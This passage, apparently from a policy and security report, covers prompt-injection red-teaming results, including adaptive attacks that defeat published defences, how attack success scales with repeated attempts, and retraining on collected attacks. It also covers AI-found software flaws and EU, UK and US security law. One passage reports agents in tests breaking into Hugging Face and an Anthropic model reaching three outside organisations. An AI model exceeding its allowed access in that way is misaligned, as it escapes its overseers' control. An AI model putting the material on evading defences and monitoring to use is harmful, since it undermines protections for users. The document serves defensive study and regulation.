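| Public bounty, which pays outsiders for working attacks | Many people attack the real product | Nobody counts the failed attempts, so it gives no success rate |

Fixed test sets also become less useful as models improve. Anthropic stopped reporting one of Gray Swan's benchmarks because its models had scored near the maximum for several releases, so the results barely distinguished one model from the next. Anthropic has published results from live bounties for some earlier models, but it was still setting up the bounty for Opus 5 when it released the model in July 2026.

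The strength of the attacker can matter more than anything about the model. Gray Swan's automated attacker originally hijacked Opus 4.6 on 0.29% of single attempts in a test where the model controls a computer through the screen. Anthropic then had Gray Swan supply a stronger attacker, and the rate for the same model rose to 20.0%. (Both figures are for the model without extended reasoning or added safeguards.)

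The word "adaptive" can mislead a reader of test results. As He and colleagues point out, some researchers use it for attackers who know how the defence works, and others for attackers who revise their attempts after seeing the results. A demanding test gives attackers both abilities.

### Twelve defences, tested again

The best evidence against relying on fixed attacks comes from *The Attacker Moves Second*, by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations. They published it in October 2025 and later presented it at the USENIX Security conference. They tailored attacks to each of twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero.

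Each attack ran in a loop. The attacker proposed candidate texts, scored the system's responses, and used the most promising candidates to propose better ones. The researchers built automated versions of this loop and also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. The table shows five of these defences.

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
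|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text by its source | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| PromptGuard | Screens incoming text with a classifier | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Screens incoming text with a classifier | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and flags any action it repeats | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

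Spotlighting had let through as few as 1% of fixed attacks, and MetaSecAlign 2%. The 71% success rate against PIGuard is far above the 28% that AutoDojo's revised attacks achieved, perhaps partly because this attacker could also see the classifier's confidence score.

On a selected group of scenarios, human participants succeeded 100% of the time and the automated search 69%. The comparison favours the people because it counts a success if any one of them found an attack. OpenAI's GPT-Red has since beaten human testers in a copy of another contest, so a careful tester would now use both people and automated attacks.

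One objection is that the attackers had almost unlimited computing power, which most criminals lack. The study tested whether each defence could be broken, but did not measure the resources needed to break it. This is the right standard for a defence whose makers call it robust, but it doesn't help much in choosing between two imperfect ones. The researchers consider classifiers useful against unsophisticated attackers, and they warn against ranking the twelve defences by success rate because the tests differed. None of the twelve restricts data with ordinary software rules, as CaMeL and FIDES do, so the results are not evidence against those designs.

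### One round compared with fifteen

*Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark that Jain, Hartmann and Li presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, measures how much an attacker gains from revising its approach. A language model attacked other models in 21 scenarios. After each round, the attacker saw the defender's response and could change its approach, while the defender treated every message as a new conversation. Attacks succeeded 0–1% of the time in the first round. Over 15 rounds, they succeeded 8.3–19.0% of the time, depending on the defender.

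Three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many different successful attacks as the best one found alone.

In this benchmark, attacks succeeded at similar average rates against Opus 4.6 (8.3%) and GPT-5.4 (11.1%), but the rates in individual scenarios could differ widely. In one scenario, attacks succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and 7% against GPT-5.4. The models' rankings also varied from scenario to scenario, with an agreement score of only 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. A company would therefore learn more from testing models on a few tasks that resemble its own than from comparing the averages.

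Judging by the published totals, each of those scenario figures comes from 15 contests, so 60% means 9 successes and 7% means 1. The 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 36–80% and 1–30%. They don't overlap, but comparing several models in 21 scenarios will produce some large gaps by chance. The researchers therefore ran follow-up tests, and *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) reports that some of these weaknesses appeared again. They also saved and replayed attacks, which helps to distinguish those that work reliably from those that succeeded by chance.

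### What zero successes can prove

If an attack has a true success rate *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no successes in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

A tester who sees no successes can therefore divide 3 by the number of trials to get a rough upper limit. The table gives exact values.

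| Trials without a success | Highest true rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 14 | 19.3% |
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 129 | 2.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The third row covers Claude Opus 5 in the browser test with auto mode on. The 129 scenarios are a safer number to use than the 1,290 attempts, because the ten attempts in each scenario use the same web page, and whatever protects the model on that page probably protects it every time. Counting all the attempts as independent failures would lower the limit to about 0.23%.

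The limit also applies only to the attacker used in the test. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Gray Swan's tool had failed to hijack Opus 4.6 in any coding scenario, even with 200 attempts at each. In July, Anthropic reported that the tool had hijacked the newer Opus 4.8 in 23 of 40 coding scenarios. Either the newer model was weaker or the tool had improved, and a limit calculated from February's zero successes could not have accounted for either change.

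### Why 200 attempts are not 200 independent chances

The same February document contains a much less flattering result. With extended reasoning but no added safeguards, attacks on Opus 4.6 in the screen-control test succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt. Given 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded at least once in 78.6% of scenarios. If the attempts had been independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would have been

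$$P(n)=1-(1-0.178)^n$$

| Attempts | If attempts were independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.8% | 17.8% |
| 8 | 79% | – |
| 10 | 86% | – |
| 30 | 99.7% | – |
| 200 | Practically 100% | 78.6% |

If attempts were independent, the success rate would have reached the level measured after 200 attempts in just eight. It rose more slowly because some scenarios are harder to break than others. Every 200-attempt rate in Anthropic's table is a multiple of one fourteenth, which fits a test with 14 scenarios, the number in the later Opus 5 test. So the attacker broke 11 scenarios and failed in all 200 attempts at each of the other three.

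In a simple model of this, three scenarios are immune and each attack on the other eleven succeeds 22.7% of the time, which gives the same 17.8% average. The share of scenarios with at least one success would then be 73% after 10 attempts and 79% after 30, and would barely rise after that. Real scenarios vary more, and this attacker also learned as it went, but immune scenarios can still make the curve flatten well below 100%.

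As with GPT-5.6 Sol, an owner's risk depends on which scenarios their tasks resemble. The added safeguards cut the attacker's success rate on a single attempt from 17.8% to 9.7%, but with 200 attempts the attacker still broke 8 of the 14 scenarios. The sample is also small, so 11 out of 14 is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 52% to 92%. Anthropic expects lower rates in real use because the test scenarios were simple and the model could always find the planted text.

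Few developers published curves showing how attack success rates grew with repeated attempts. When VentureBeat compared Opus 4.6 with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, neither OpenAI nor Google had reported this data.

### When more training attacks made agents weaker

Developers use the attacks they find to train the next version of a model. In November 2026, He and colleagues tested whether finding more attacks makes that model safer, using two published attack programs, PISmith and RL-Hammer. Each program attacked two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-8B, on 560 practice tasks, and the researchers kept every injection that worked. PISmith succeeded more often, breaking into 68.75% of the tasks on Qwen3-4B, compared with 33.39% for RL-Hammer.

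The researchers then retrained each model on each collection in two ways. One method trained the model to imitate recordings of correct behaviour, and the other rewarded it for finishing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's. Finally, they tested the models on 40 tasks from AgentDojo, using three attacks that were not used in training, and recorded the highest of the three success rates.

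| Model | Retraining method | Hijacked after PISmith's attacks | Hijacked after RL-Hammer's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Reward | 19 of 40 (47.5%) | 11 of 40 (27.5%) |
| Qwen3-4B | Imitation | 5 of 40 (12.5%) | 6 of 40 (15.0%) |
| Llama-8B | Reward | 11 of 40 (27.5%) | 10 of 40 (25.0%) |
| Llama-8B | Imitation | 8 of 40 (20.0%) | 6 of 40 (15.0%) |

PISmith supplied the larger collection of attacks for both models, with 7,132 versus 4,282 for Qwen3-4B and 1,783 versus 1,671 for Llama-8B. Yet its collection produced the weaker agent in three of the four comparisons.

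Three of the four differences are only one or two tasks, so the finding depends mostly on the first row. Even that gap could arise by chance slightly more than one time in twenty, the limit researchers usually accept. The tasks were also unusually hard to defend. The researchers picked these 40 because simple attacks had already worked on them (Zorz, 2026, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands*). The experiment is good evidence that a larger collection doesn't reliably help, but weaker evidence that it does harm.

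The proposed explanation is convincing. An attack program that earns a reward for each success can keep earning rewards by repeating one trick that works. Both programs include checks meant to force variety, but the checks compare wording. The RL-Hammer paper had reported that the program could satisfy its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. A model trained on thousands of rewordings of one trick learns to resist that trick but stays vulnerable to others, much as Mądry and colleagues' image classifiers learned to resist only the narrow attack they had trained on.

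To test the explanation, He and colleagues sorted the collected attacks by technique and had a language model rate, from 0 to 1, how well those techniques accounted for attacks from another source. The score for RL-Hammer's collection levelled off at about 0.20 for Qwen3-4B, and the score for PISmith's stopped improving after an early stage. *AutoPI* (2026) cites a similar result, in which the success rate of an unfamiliar kind of attack rose from 25.7% to 30.7% after developers added attacks based on just two templates to a model's training.

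The researchers' own system, PIPETTE, gives the attack program an extra reward for a working attack that uses a new technique. Its collection of attacks for Qwen3-4B scored about 0.60. Attackers who could revise their text about 250 times then hijacked the retrained agents on at most 10% of the 40 tasks. The retrained Qwen3-4B also completed slightly more ordinary tasks than the original (64.95% against 61.86%), whereas imitation training on RL-Hammer's attacks had cut the share that Llama-8B completed from 40% to 15%. Nobody has published the same comparison for a model the size of a commercial assistant. Still, a vendor who advertises the number of attacks used in training should be able to say how many different techniques they contain.

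### Why retraining is not like patching

A programmer who adds a check for forged clicks can read the new code and confirm that it applies to every click. Retraining a model to resist an attack changes many parameters that the model also uses for other tasks, so nobody can confirm by reading the parameters that the attack no longer works.

Testers can check whether retraining fixed a flaw only by trying the attack again. If an attack that worked 20% of the time before retraining fails 20 times in a row afterwards, the training almost certainly helped, because this would happen only about 1% of the time if nothing had changed. But the attack's true success rate could still be as high as 14%. Showing that it is below 1% would take about 300 failures in a row, and that would cover only one wording of the attack.

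Retraining that fixes one weakness can also create another. *AutoPI* cites a case in which developers trained a model to recognise injections in tool results, and early versions then became more likely to follow instructions in text that a user pasted in. Anthropic later reported the same kind of weakness in Opus 5.5. A maker therefore has to repeat all the tests after each round of training, including those for ordinary tasks.

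Retraining a model takes time, so it is usually sensible to start with a fix outside the model. The maker can remove the tool that an attack abuses, require confirmation for one kind of action, or block the route through which data leaked. Microsoft did something similar when it repaired EchoLeak on its own servers. Retraining can follow once testers have collected enough variations of the attack for the model to learn to resist more than one specific wording.

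### Disclosure and monitoring after release

Outsiders find many of the flaws that a maker's own tests miss. In coordinated disclosure, they report a flaw privately and give the maker time to fix it before they publish. A deadline protects users from a maker who would prefer to do nothing, but it can't guarantee a repair. Researchers who extracted novels from chatbots allowed 90 days, and their method still worked on some systems when that time ended.

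Flaws in models are harder to confirm than flaws in ordinary software because the same prompt may succeed once and fail the next five times. Rando and colleagues add that companies often update commercial models without announcing it, so a researcher who repeats a test may be testing a different system. A useful report therefore records the model's version and settings, the full exchange, and how many attempts failed.

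Anthropic investigated a researcher's public claim about Claude Fable 5 by examining the researcher's examples and reviewing recent usage. According to SecurityWeek, the company concluded that some of the examples had come from a different model and the rest contained only general information that was already public. It also found no sign that anyone had got around the safeguards to produce dangerous material. Outsiders can compare the examples with public sources, but only Anthropic can see the usage records, so others have to take its second conclusion on trust.

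Monitoring gives a maker another advantage because failed attempts leave traces. If the maker's software had an independent 2% chance of noticing each attempt, an attacker who needed 200 attempts would escape notice less than 2% of the time, while one who needed eight would escape about 85% of the time. Good monitoring can thus make the far end of the Opus 4.6 curve hard to reach, but it does little about attacks that work early. It also can't detect attempts on a private copy of an open model. Makers who catch an attack can add it to their tests, and in some cases the law requires them to report it.

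### A hundred thousand flaws in ordinary software

Much of an AI product is conventional code, such as the browser extension, the app that displays the answers, and libraries like LiteLLM. AI systems have become very good at finding flaws in such code. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20% of the flaws in one benchmark at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026.

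The public catalogue of software flaws has grown accordingly. By mid-November it had passed 100,000 new entries for 2026, or about 310 a day (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*). Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, according to Google figures (Greig, 2026, *Google*).

Since April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing has given selected companies and open-source developers access to the company's Mythos model to search important software for flaws. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws it reports to open-source projects. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) describes a count of the ledger by the security firm VulnCheck. In early November, the ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to the software's maintainers.

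VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) attributes the gap partly to the quality of the reports. It counts 1,654 duplicates and notes that the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. However, outside reviewers had confirmed 6,009 of the 6,376 candidates they examined (94.2%), according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). Both accounts can be right, because a real flaw can still be a duplicate or too minor for a maintainer to treat as a security problem.

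The count of fixes was probably also too low. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that the ledger leaves out whatever partners such as Microsoft and Cisco repair in their own products. The ledger also seems to record fixes late. The number of fixes rose by only 15 between early September and early November, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reported a total of 629 by the end of November. Maintainers are unlikely to have sped up that much in four weeks, so Anthropic had probably not yet recorded many earlier repairs. Even so, 629 is only about 12% of the 5,087 flaws in that count.

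People's time limits how quickly flaws can be confirmed and repaired. By October, Anthropic had found more than 29,000 possible flaws but had checked only about 6,000 by hand. Each confirmed report goes to a maintainer, often a volunteer, who has to understand it, write a repair and make sure the repair breaks nothing else.

As of July, attackers were known to have exploited about 1% of the flaws that AI had found (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). The greater danger may come after a flaw is repaired. Google's researchers told Greig that attackers may find it easier to have AI compare the old and new versions of a program to learn what a patch fixed than to discover a new flaw. Each published patch then helps attackers target anyone who hasn't installed it. A phone assistant can update itself overnight, but a plant's controllers may have to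 wait months for the next shutdown before they can be patched.

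## What the law requires of product makers and infrastructure operators

European law will explicitly require the makers of some AI systems to defend against data poisoning and adversarial examples, starting in December 2027 at the earliest. It already requires makers of connected products to report attacks on those products, and suppliers of the most powerful AI models to test their models against attackers. Britain has a voluntary code for AI security. The United States has binding rules for some industries, such as medical devices and electricity, but none for AI products in general.

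Three EU laws matter most. The AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. The Cyber Resilience Act covers almost any product that contains software and connects to a device or network, whether or not it uses AI. NIS2, a directive that each member state turns into national law, covers organisations that run essential services such as power and water.

| EU rule | Who must comply | How they show it | Applies from | Maximum fine |
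|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act: reporting | Makers of connected products | Reports to the authorities | 11 September 2026 | €15 million or 2.5% |
| Cyber Resilience Act: design and updates | Makers of connected products | A declaration, after a self-assessment or an outside examination | 11 December 2027 | €15 million or 2.5% |
| AI Act: general-purpose models | Suppliers of models | Documents, often based on a code of practice | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
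| AI Act: high-risk uses, such as infrastructure | Suppliers and operators | Self-assessment by the supplier, in the case of infrastructure | 2 December 2027 | €15 million or 3% |
| AI Act: high-risk AI in regulated products | Makers | The assessment that the product's own law requires | 2 August 2028 | €15 million or 3% |
| NIS2 | Mostly medium and large operators | Inspections and audits | National laws, due by 17 October 2024 | At least €10 million or 2% for the most important operators |

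The percentages refer to worldwide annual turnover, and the maximum fine for a large company is whichever figure is higher. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could pay up to €60 million for breaching the AI Act duties listed in the table.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), known as the digital omnibus on AI, set the two dates for high-risk systems. It postponed the rules by 16 months for high-risk uses and by 12 months for AI in regulated products because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The National Law Review warns companies not to treat the delay as a general pause.

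The omnibus also clarifies an exemption that could last much longer than the delay. If a supplier lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption suits machines that stay the same for years, but it could discourage AI suppliers from making significant changes, including ones that would improve security.

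### Article 15 of the AI Act

Article 15 applies only to high-risk systems. Its text, which appears in full in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. It uses "robustness" more narrowly than machine learning researchers do, to mean resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies, for example through a backup or failsafe. Deliberate attacks come under cybersecurity. Where appropriate, suppliers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control five kinds of problem:

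- data poisoning
- poisoning of ready-made components used in training
- adversarial examples
- attacks on confidentiality
- flaws in the model

The list is not exhaustive, and it does not mention prompt injection. But the article also requires systems to be resilient against outsiders who try to alter their "use, outputs or performance" by exploiting their weaknesses, and an attacker who hijacks an assistant with a planted email fits that description.

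Suppliers must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but Article 15 doesn't require them to publish an attack success rate, so a buyer may not learn how the system performs under attack.

Companies can show compliance most easily by following a harmonised standard, which a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. Once the EU cites the standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that products following it meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) notes that the delay gives the standards committee time to finish the standards.

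Article 15 doesn't apply directly to cars, because the AI Act leaves them to the EU's vehicle laws, which are supposed to include corresponding requirements later. The omnibus moved industrial machinery into the same group. The Commission must add AI requirements to the machinery law, and they must apply by 2 August 2028.

### Design, updates and reporting under the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act places most of its duties on manufacturers, who must assess a product's security risks before selling it and keep the assessment up to date. Importers and distributors must check that the manufacturer has met its obligations. The Act covers more than AI, but several of its requirements are relevant to attacks on AI products.

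| What the manufacturer must do | Example of a problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Sell the product without known exploitable vulnerabilities | A browser assistant that accepts forged clicks |
| Protect commands from changes the user did not authorise | A planted email that makes an assistant unlock a door |
| Limit the ways into the product | A tool that the assistant doesn't need |
| Reduce the impact of an incident | An open route for sending stolen data out |
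| Check third-party components and list at least the main ones | A malicious release of a software library |

Manufacturers must fix vulnerabilities for as long as people can be expected to use the product, and for at least five years unless its expected life is shorter. They must provide free security updates, install them automatically by default where applicable, and tell buyers when support will end.

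Where technically feasible, they must also separate security updates from new features. This will be difficult when the fix involves retraining a language model, because retraining can also change how the model handles ordinary requests.

The reporting duty already applies, even to products sold years ago, and covers severe security incidents and actively exploited vulnerabilities. Manufacturers must send an early warning to the national incident response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, within 24 hours, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. They must also inform affected users. A flaw that only researchers have demonstrated, such as EchoLeak, wouldn't count as actively exploited, though a manufacturer can report it voluntarily.

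Most manufacturers can assess their own products, but "important" products face stricter rules, which depend on their class. Makers of Class I products, which include browsers, password managers and smart home assistants, can do their own assessment only if they fully apply a harmonised standard, common EU specifications or a suitable certification scheme. Otherwise, an outside body must examine the product. Class II products, which include firewalls, always need either a certificate or an examination by an outside body.

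The standards are late here too. The first one to support the Act came out on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. *The Commission's Draft Amendment Pushes the CRA's 2026 Harmonised-Standard Deadlines Back* (2026) reports that in July the Commission had proposed giving the drafters two more months for the standards due in 2026. DIGITALEUROPE, an industry association, had asked the EU to tie the Act's dates to the availability of standards in *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026). Without standards, more makers of class I products will need an outside examination, and there may be too few qualified bodies to examine them all.

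### How compliance with one law can count for the other

A high-risk AI product may come under both Acts. To avoid making its manufacturer prove the same thing twice, Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act treats the product as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if three conditions hold:

1. The product meets the Cyber Resilience Act's design requirements.
2. The manufacturer's process for handling vulnerabilities meets that Act's requirements.
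3. The manufacturer's declaration shows that the product reaches the level of protection that Article 15 demands.

The omnibus added a matching rule to the AI Act. The shortcut covers adversarial examples and poisoning, because Article 15 classes them as cybersecurity issues. It doesn't cover accuracy or robustness, so the manufacturer still has to show separately that the system copes with faults and errors.

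This creates a risk that nobody will test for either attack. The Cyber Resilience Act's design requirements are general and mention neither. A manufacturer could encrypt its data, control access and issue updates without testing the camera with an altered image. The third condition should prevent this, and under the AI Act's recitals, which guide interpretation, the risk assessment should consider such attacks. Whether manufacturers test seriously will depend on how much detail the standards require.

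### General-purpose models and the first enforcement cases

A product maker often buys its language model from another company. The AI Act requires suppliers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, to keep technical documentation and give information about the models to companies that build on them. Suppliers of models already on sale on 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

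Suppliers have further duties if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. They must evaluate the model using methods that include adversarial testing, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the computers it runs on. A code of practice describes how to meet these duties, but following it, unlike following a harmonised standard, does not create a presumption of compliance.

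The Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in the autumn of 2026. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the requests on 14 October. They concern incidents during tests that summer, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, said that the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used.

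The European Commission could open formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026 or delay them until January, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat them as failures of risk assessment. The Act gives that argument some support because it requires suppliers to address systemic risks from a model's development as well as its sale or use. The exemption also does not cover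 testing in real-world conditions, although the companies could reply that they never intended their agents to leave the test environment. If the companies are right, the Act would leave a gap at the stage when developers run their most dangerous tests.

### A home assistant that can unlock a door

Suppose the maker of the hypothetical kitchen assistant plans to launch it in the EU in January 2028. The speaker reads its owner's email, can unlock the front door, and uses another company's language model.

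The Cyber Resilience Act puts smart home assistants and smart door locks in class I. A product's core function determines its category, according to the recitals of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2392* (2025). For example, a smartphone that includes a password manager doesn't count as a password manager. A smart speaker therefore counts as an assistant, and the maker of a lock sold separately is responsible for it as a separate product.

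The maker can carry out its own assessment of the speaker if it fully applies a suitable harmonised standard. *Cybersecurity requirements for smart home general purpose virtual assistants* (2026), from the European standards organisation ETSI, is a draft of such a standard. ETSI expected substantial changes to this April draft before publication in the second half of 2026. If the EU has not cited the final version by launch, the maker will probably need an outside examination.

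The speaker is probably not high-risk under the AI Act. To be high-risk as part of a regulated product, an AI system must be a safety component or the product itself, and the product must require a third-party assessment. Under the omnibus, an assessment doesn't count if it is required solely because of risks unrelated to health and safety. A regulator might disagree because hacking a lock can put people in danger, but the legislators wrote the new definition to exclude convenience features. The doorbell camera could change the answer if it identifies visitors by comparing their faces with a database, because the Act lists remote biometric identification as a separate high-risk use.

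If a smart speaker that reads email and controls a door lock is not high-risk, Article 15 of the EU AI Act doesn't apply, and the owner's legal protection against a hostile email depends on the Cyber Resilience Act. That Act forbids selling a product with known exploitable vulnerabilities, but it counts a vulnerability as exploitable only if an attacker could effectively use it under practical operating conditions. Without that limit, compliance would look impossible for any product with a language model, since prompt injection is well known and nobody has eliminated it. If the lock requires a code that the owner types on its keypad, a planted email can still hijack the assistant but can't open the door, which gives the maker a much better argument that it has complied.

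Now suppose that the maker left out the code, and learns at 9:00 one Monday that burglars are using planted emails to open doors.

| Deadline | What the maker must do |
|---|---|
| Tuesday, 9:00 | Send an early warning |
| Thursday, 9:00 | Describe the product, the flaw, and what the maker and owners can do about it |
| 14 days after a fix is available | Send a final report on the flaw, its severity and the fix |

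The maker must also tell affected owners, but the Act sets no deadline in hours for this. The maker could stop the burglaries quickly by disabling unlocking on its servers, then retrain the model or add the code. If it can't make the product compliant, it must withdraw or recall it.

If the maker had launched the same speaker in 2026, the reporting rules would apply, but most of the Act's other duties would apply only if the maker substantially modified the speaker after 11 December 2027. Until that date, older EU rules for radio equipment require internet-connected devices to protect networks and personal data, and to guard against fraud if they handle payments.

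### AI in European infrastructure

The AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The omnibus narrowed the meaning of "safety component". A system now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce danger to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A system used only for convenience, efficiency or better performance doesn't qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

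The definition would probably apply to typical systems as follows.

| AI system | Safety component? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Shuts down a boiler at high pressure | Yes | Its purpose is to prevent danger |
| Adjusts chlorine in drinking water to save money | Yes | A failure could harm people's health |
| Predicts when a generator will need maintenance | Usually not | It improves performance, and separate alarms protect the generator |
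| Summarises manuals for engineers | No | It is a convenience |

The third row shows a weakness in the definition. If a plant came to rely on the model and removed its separate alarms, a model failure could become dangerous, even though neither the model nor its supplier's stated purpose had changed.

The supplier of a high-risk system must meet Article 15 and other requirements, such as keeping logs and making human oversight possible. For infrastructure systems, the supplier assesses its own compliance, and no outside body has to check it. The operator must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. The supplier must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days.

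NIS2 covers the rest of the operator's computers, including AI that is not high-risk, but has no separate rules for AI. Operators must manage security risks throughout their networks, including through backups, access control, staff training and the security of their suppliers. They must report significant incidents on a schedule similar to the Cyber Resilience Act's, with a warning within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. Senior managers must approve the security measures and can be liable for failures.

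Operators can use these duties when they negotiate with suppliers. The guidance from CISA and its Australian counterpart recommends asking suppliers for a software inventory and a list of AI features, and NIS2 gives operators a legal reason to insist. But NIS2 mostly covers organisations with at least 50 employees or more than €10 million in turnover and assets, so many small water utilities fall outside it unless their government includes them.

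One attack could trigger several reports. If someone tampered with an AI product in a power station, the operator might have to report it under NIS2 and the manufacturer under the Cyber Resilience Act. The AI Act might require a further report if the system was high-risk. DIGITALEUROPE has asked for one form and one place to send it, which would let engineers spend more of the first three days responding to the attack.

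### The British code and the vehicle regulation

The British government published its Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in January 2025. The code is voluntary, so there is no deadline or fine. Its 13 principles cover an AI system from its design to the disposal of its data, and they are more specific about machine learning than the Cyber Resilience Act. Under the code, for example, developers should publish hashes of model components so that recipients can check them, record where public training data came from, and limit how fast outsiders can query a model.

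ETSI turned the code into a technical specification and then into a European standard, EN 304 223. A buyer in any country can make it binding on a supplier by contract. But it is not a harmonised standard under the AI Act, so following it does not create a presumption of compliance with Article 15.

Since April 2024, Britain has required makers of connected consumer products to avoid universal default passwords, provide a contact for reporting flaws, and say how long they will supply security updates. Companies that break these rules can be fined up to £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue. The rules would apply to the kitchen assistant, but they don't require its maker to test it against planted emails.

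For cars, the main international rule is UN Regulation 155, which the EU, Japan and others apply. In the EU, it has covered new vehicle types since July 2022 and all new vehicles since July 2024. A manufacturer needs two approvals. The first, which lasts up to three years, certifies its system for managing cyber risks throughout a vehicle's life. The second covers each vehicle type and requires the manufacturer to identify risks, protect against them and do "appropriate and sufficient testing". The manufacturer must also report on attacks at least once a year. Without approval, it can't sell the car, and the European Commission can fine it up to €30,000 for each non-compliant vehicle.

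The regulation's list of threats concentrates on servers, communications, software updates and stored data. Manufacturers must also consider any other relevant risk, which could include stickers on road signs, but the regulation sets no maximum attack success rate for sign-recognition systems. The car whose stop-sign function failed every time in the tests by Wang and colleagues could therefore have been approved without the approval authority asking for such a test.

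### Sector rules and gaps in the United States

American law is strictest where an industry already had a strong regulator. Since March 2023, companies seeking approval for an internet-connected medical device have had to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a plan for handling vulnerabilities, a list of the device's software components, and evidence that the device is reasonably secure. The FDA can keep a device off the market if its maker doesn't provide them. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA listed data poisoning, model theft and inputs designed to fool a model among the risks that makers of AI-enabled devices should address, but FDA guidance is not binding.

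Owners and operators of large power plants and high-voltage transmission lines must follow the Critical Infrastructure Protection standards. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation writes the standards and audits compliance, and a federal commission approves them. Fines can exceed $1 million per violation per day. The topics covered include access, suppliers and software changes. One standard requires operators to check for and evaluate new security patches at least every 35 days. The standards treat AI as ordinary software and mostly exclude local distribution lines.

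Water utilities, including those attacked in July 2026, face much weaker rules than large power companies. A 2018 law requires water utilities that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks every five years, including risks to electronic systems, but it doesn't set minimum defences. In 2023, the Environmental Protection Agency tried to add cybersecurity to state inspections, but withdrew the requirement after several states and water associations sued.

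The federal highway safety regulator's cybersecurity advice for carmakers is also voluntary, but the regulator can act when a weakness amounts to a safety defect. In 2015, Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles after researchers took control of a Jeep over the internet. This approach addresses flaws after someone finds them, whereas UN Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to look for them before the sale.

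No general federal law requires the maker of a chatbot or home assistant to test it against attackers. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misleads customers about security or treats them unfairly. NIST offers voluntary documents such as its AI Risk Management Framework and a profile for generative AI. In December 2025 it released a preliminary draft of another profile, which applies its general cybersecurity framework to AI. Companies can use these profiles to organise their work, and customers can write them into contracts, but ignoring them carries no penalty in itself.

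Some states have gone further. Since 2020, California has required connected devices to have "reasonable" security features suited to the device's function and the data it holds. Another California law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most powerful models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and secure their models' parameters. They must also report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. Fines can reach $1 million per violation. Because this law concerns catastrophes, it would not normally cover a hijacked door lock.

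### Can a standard define adequate robustness?

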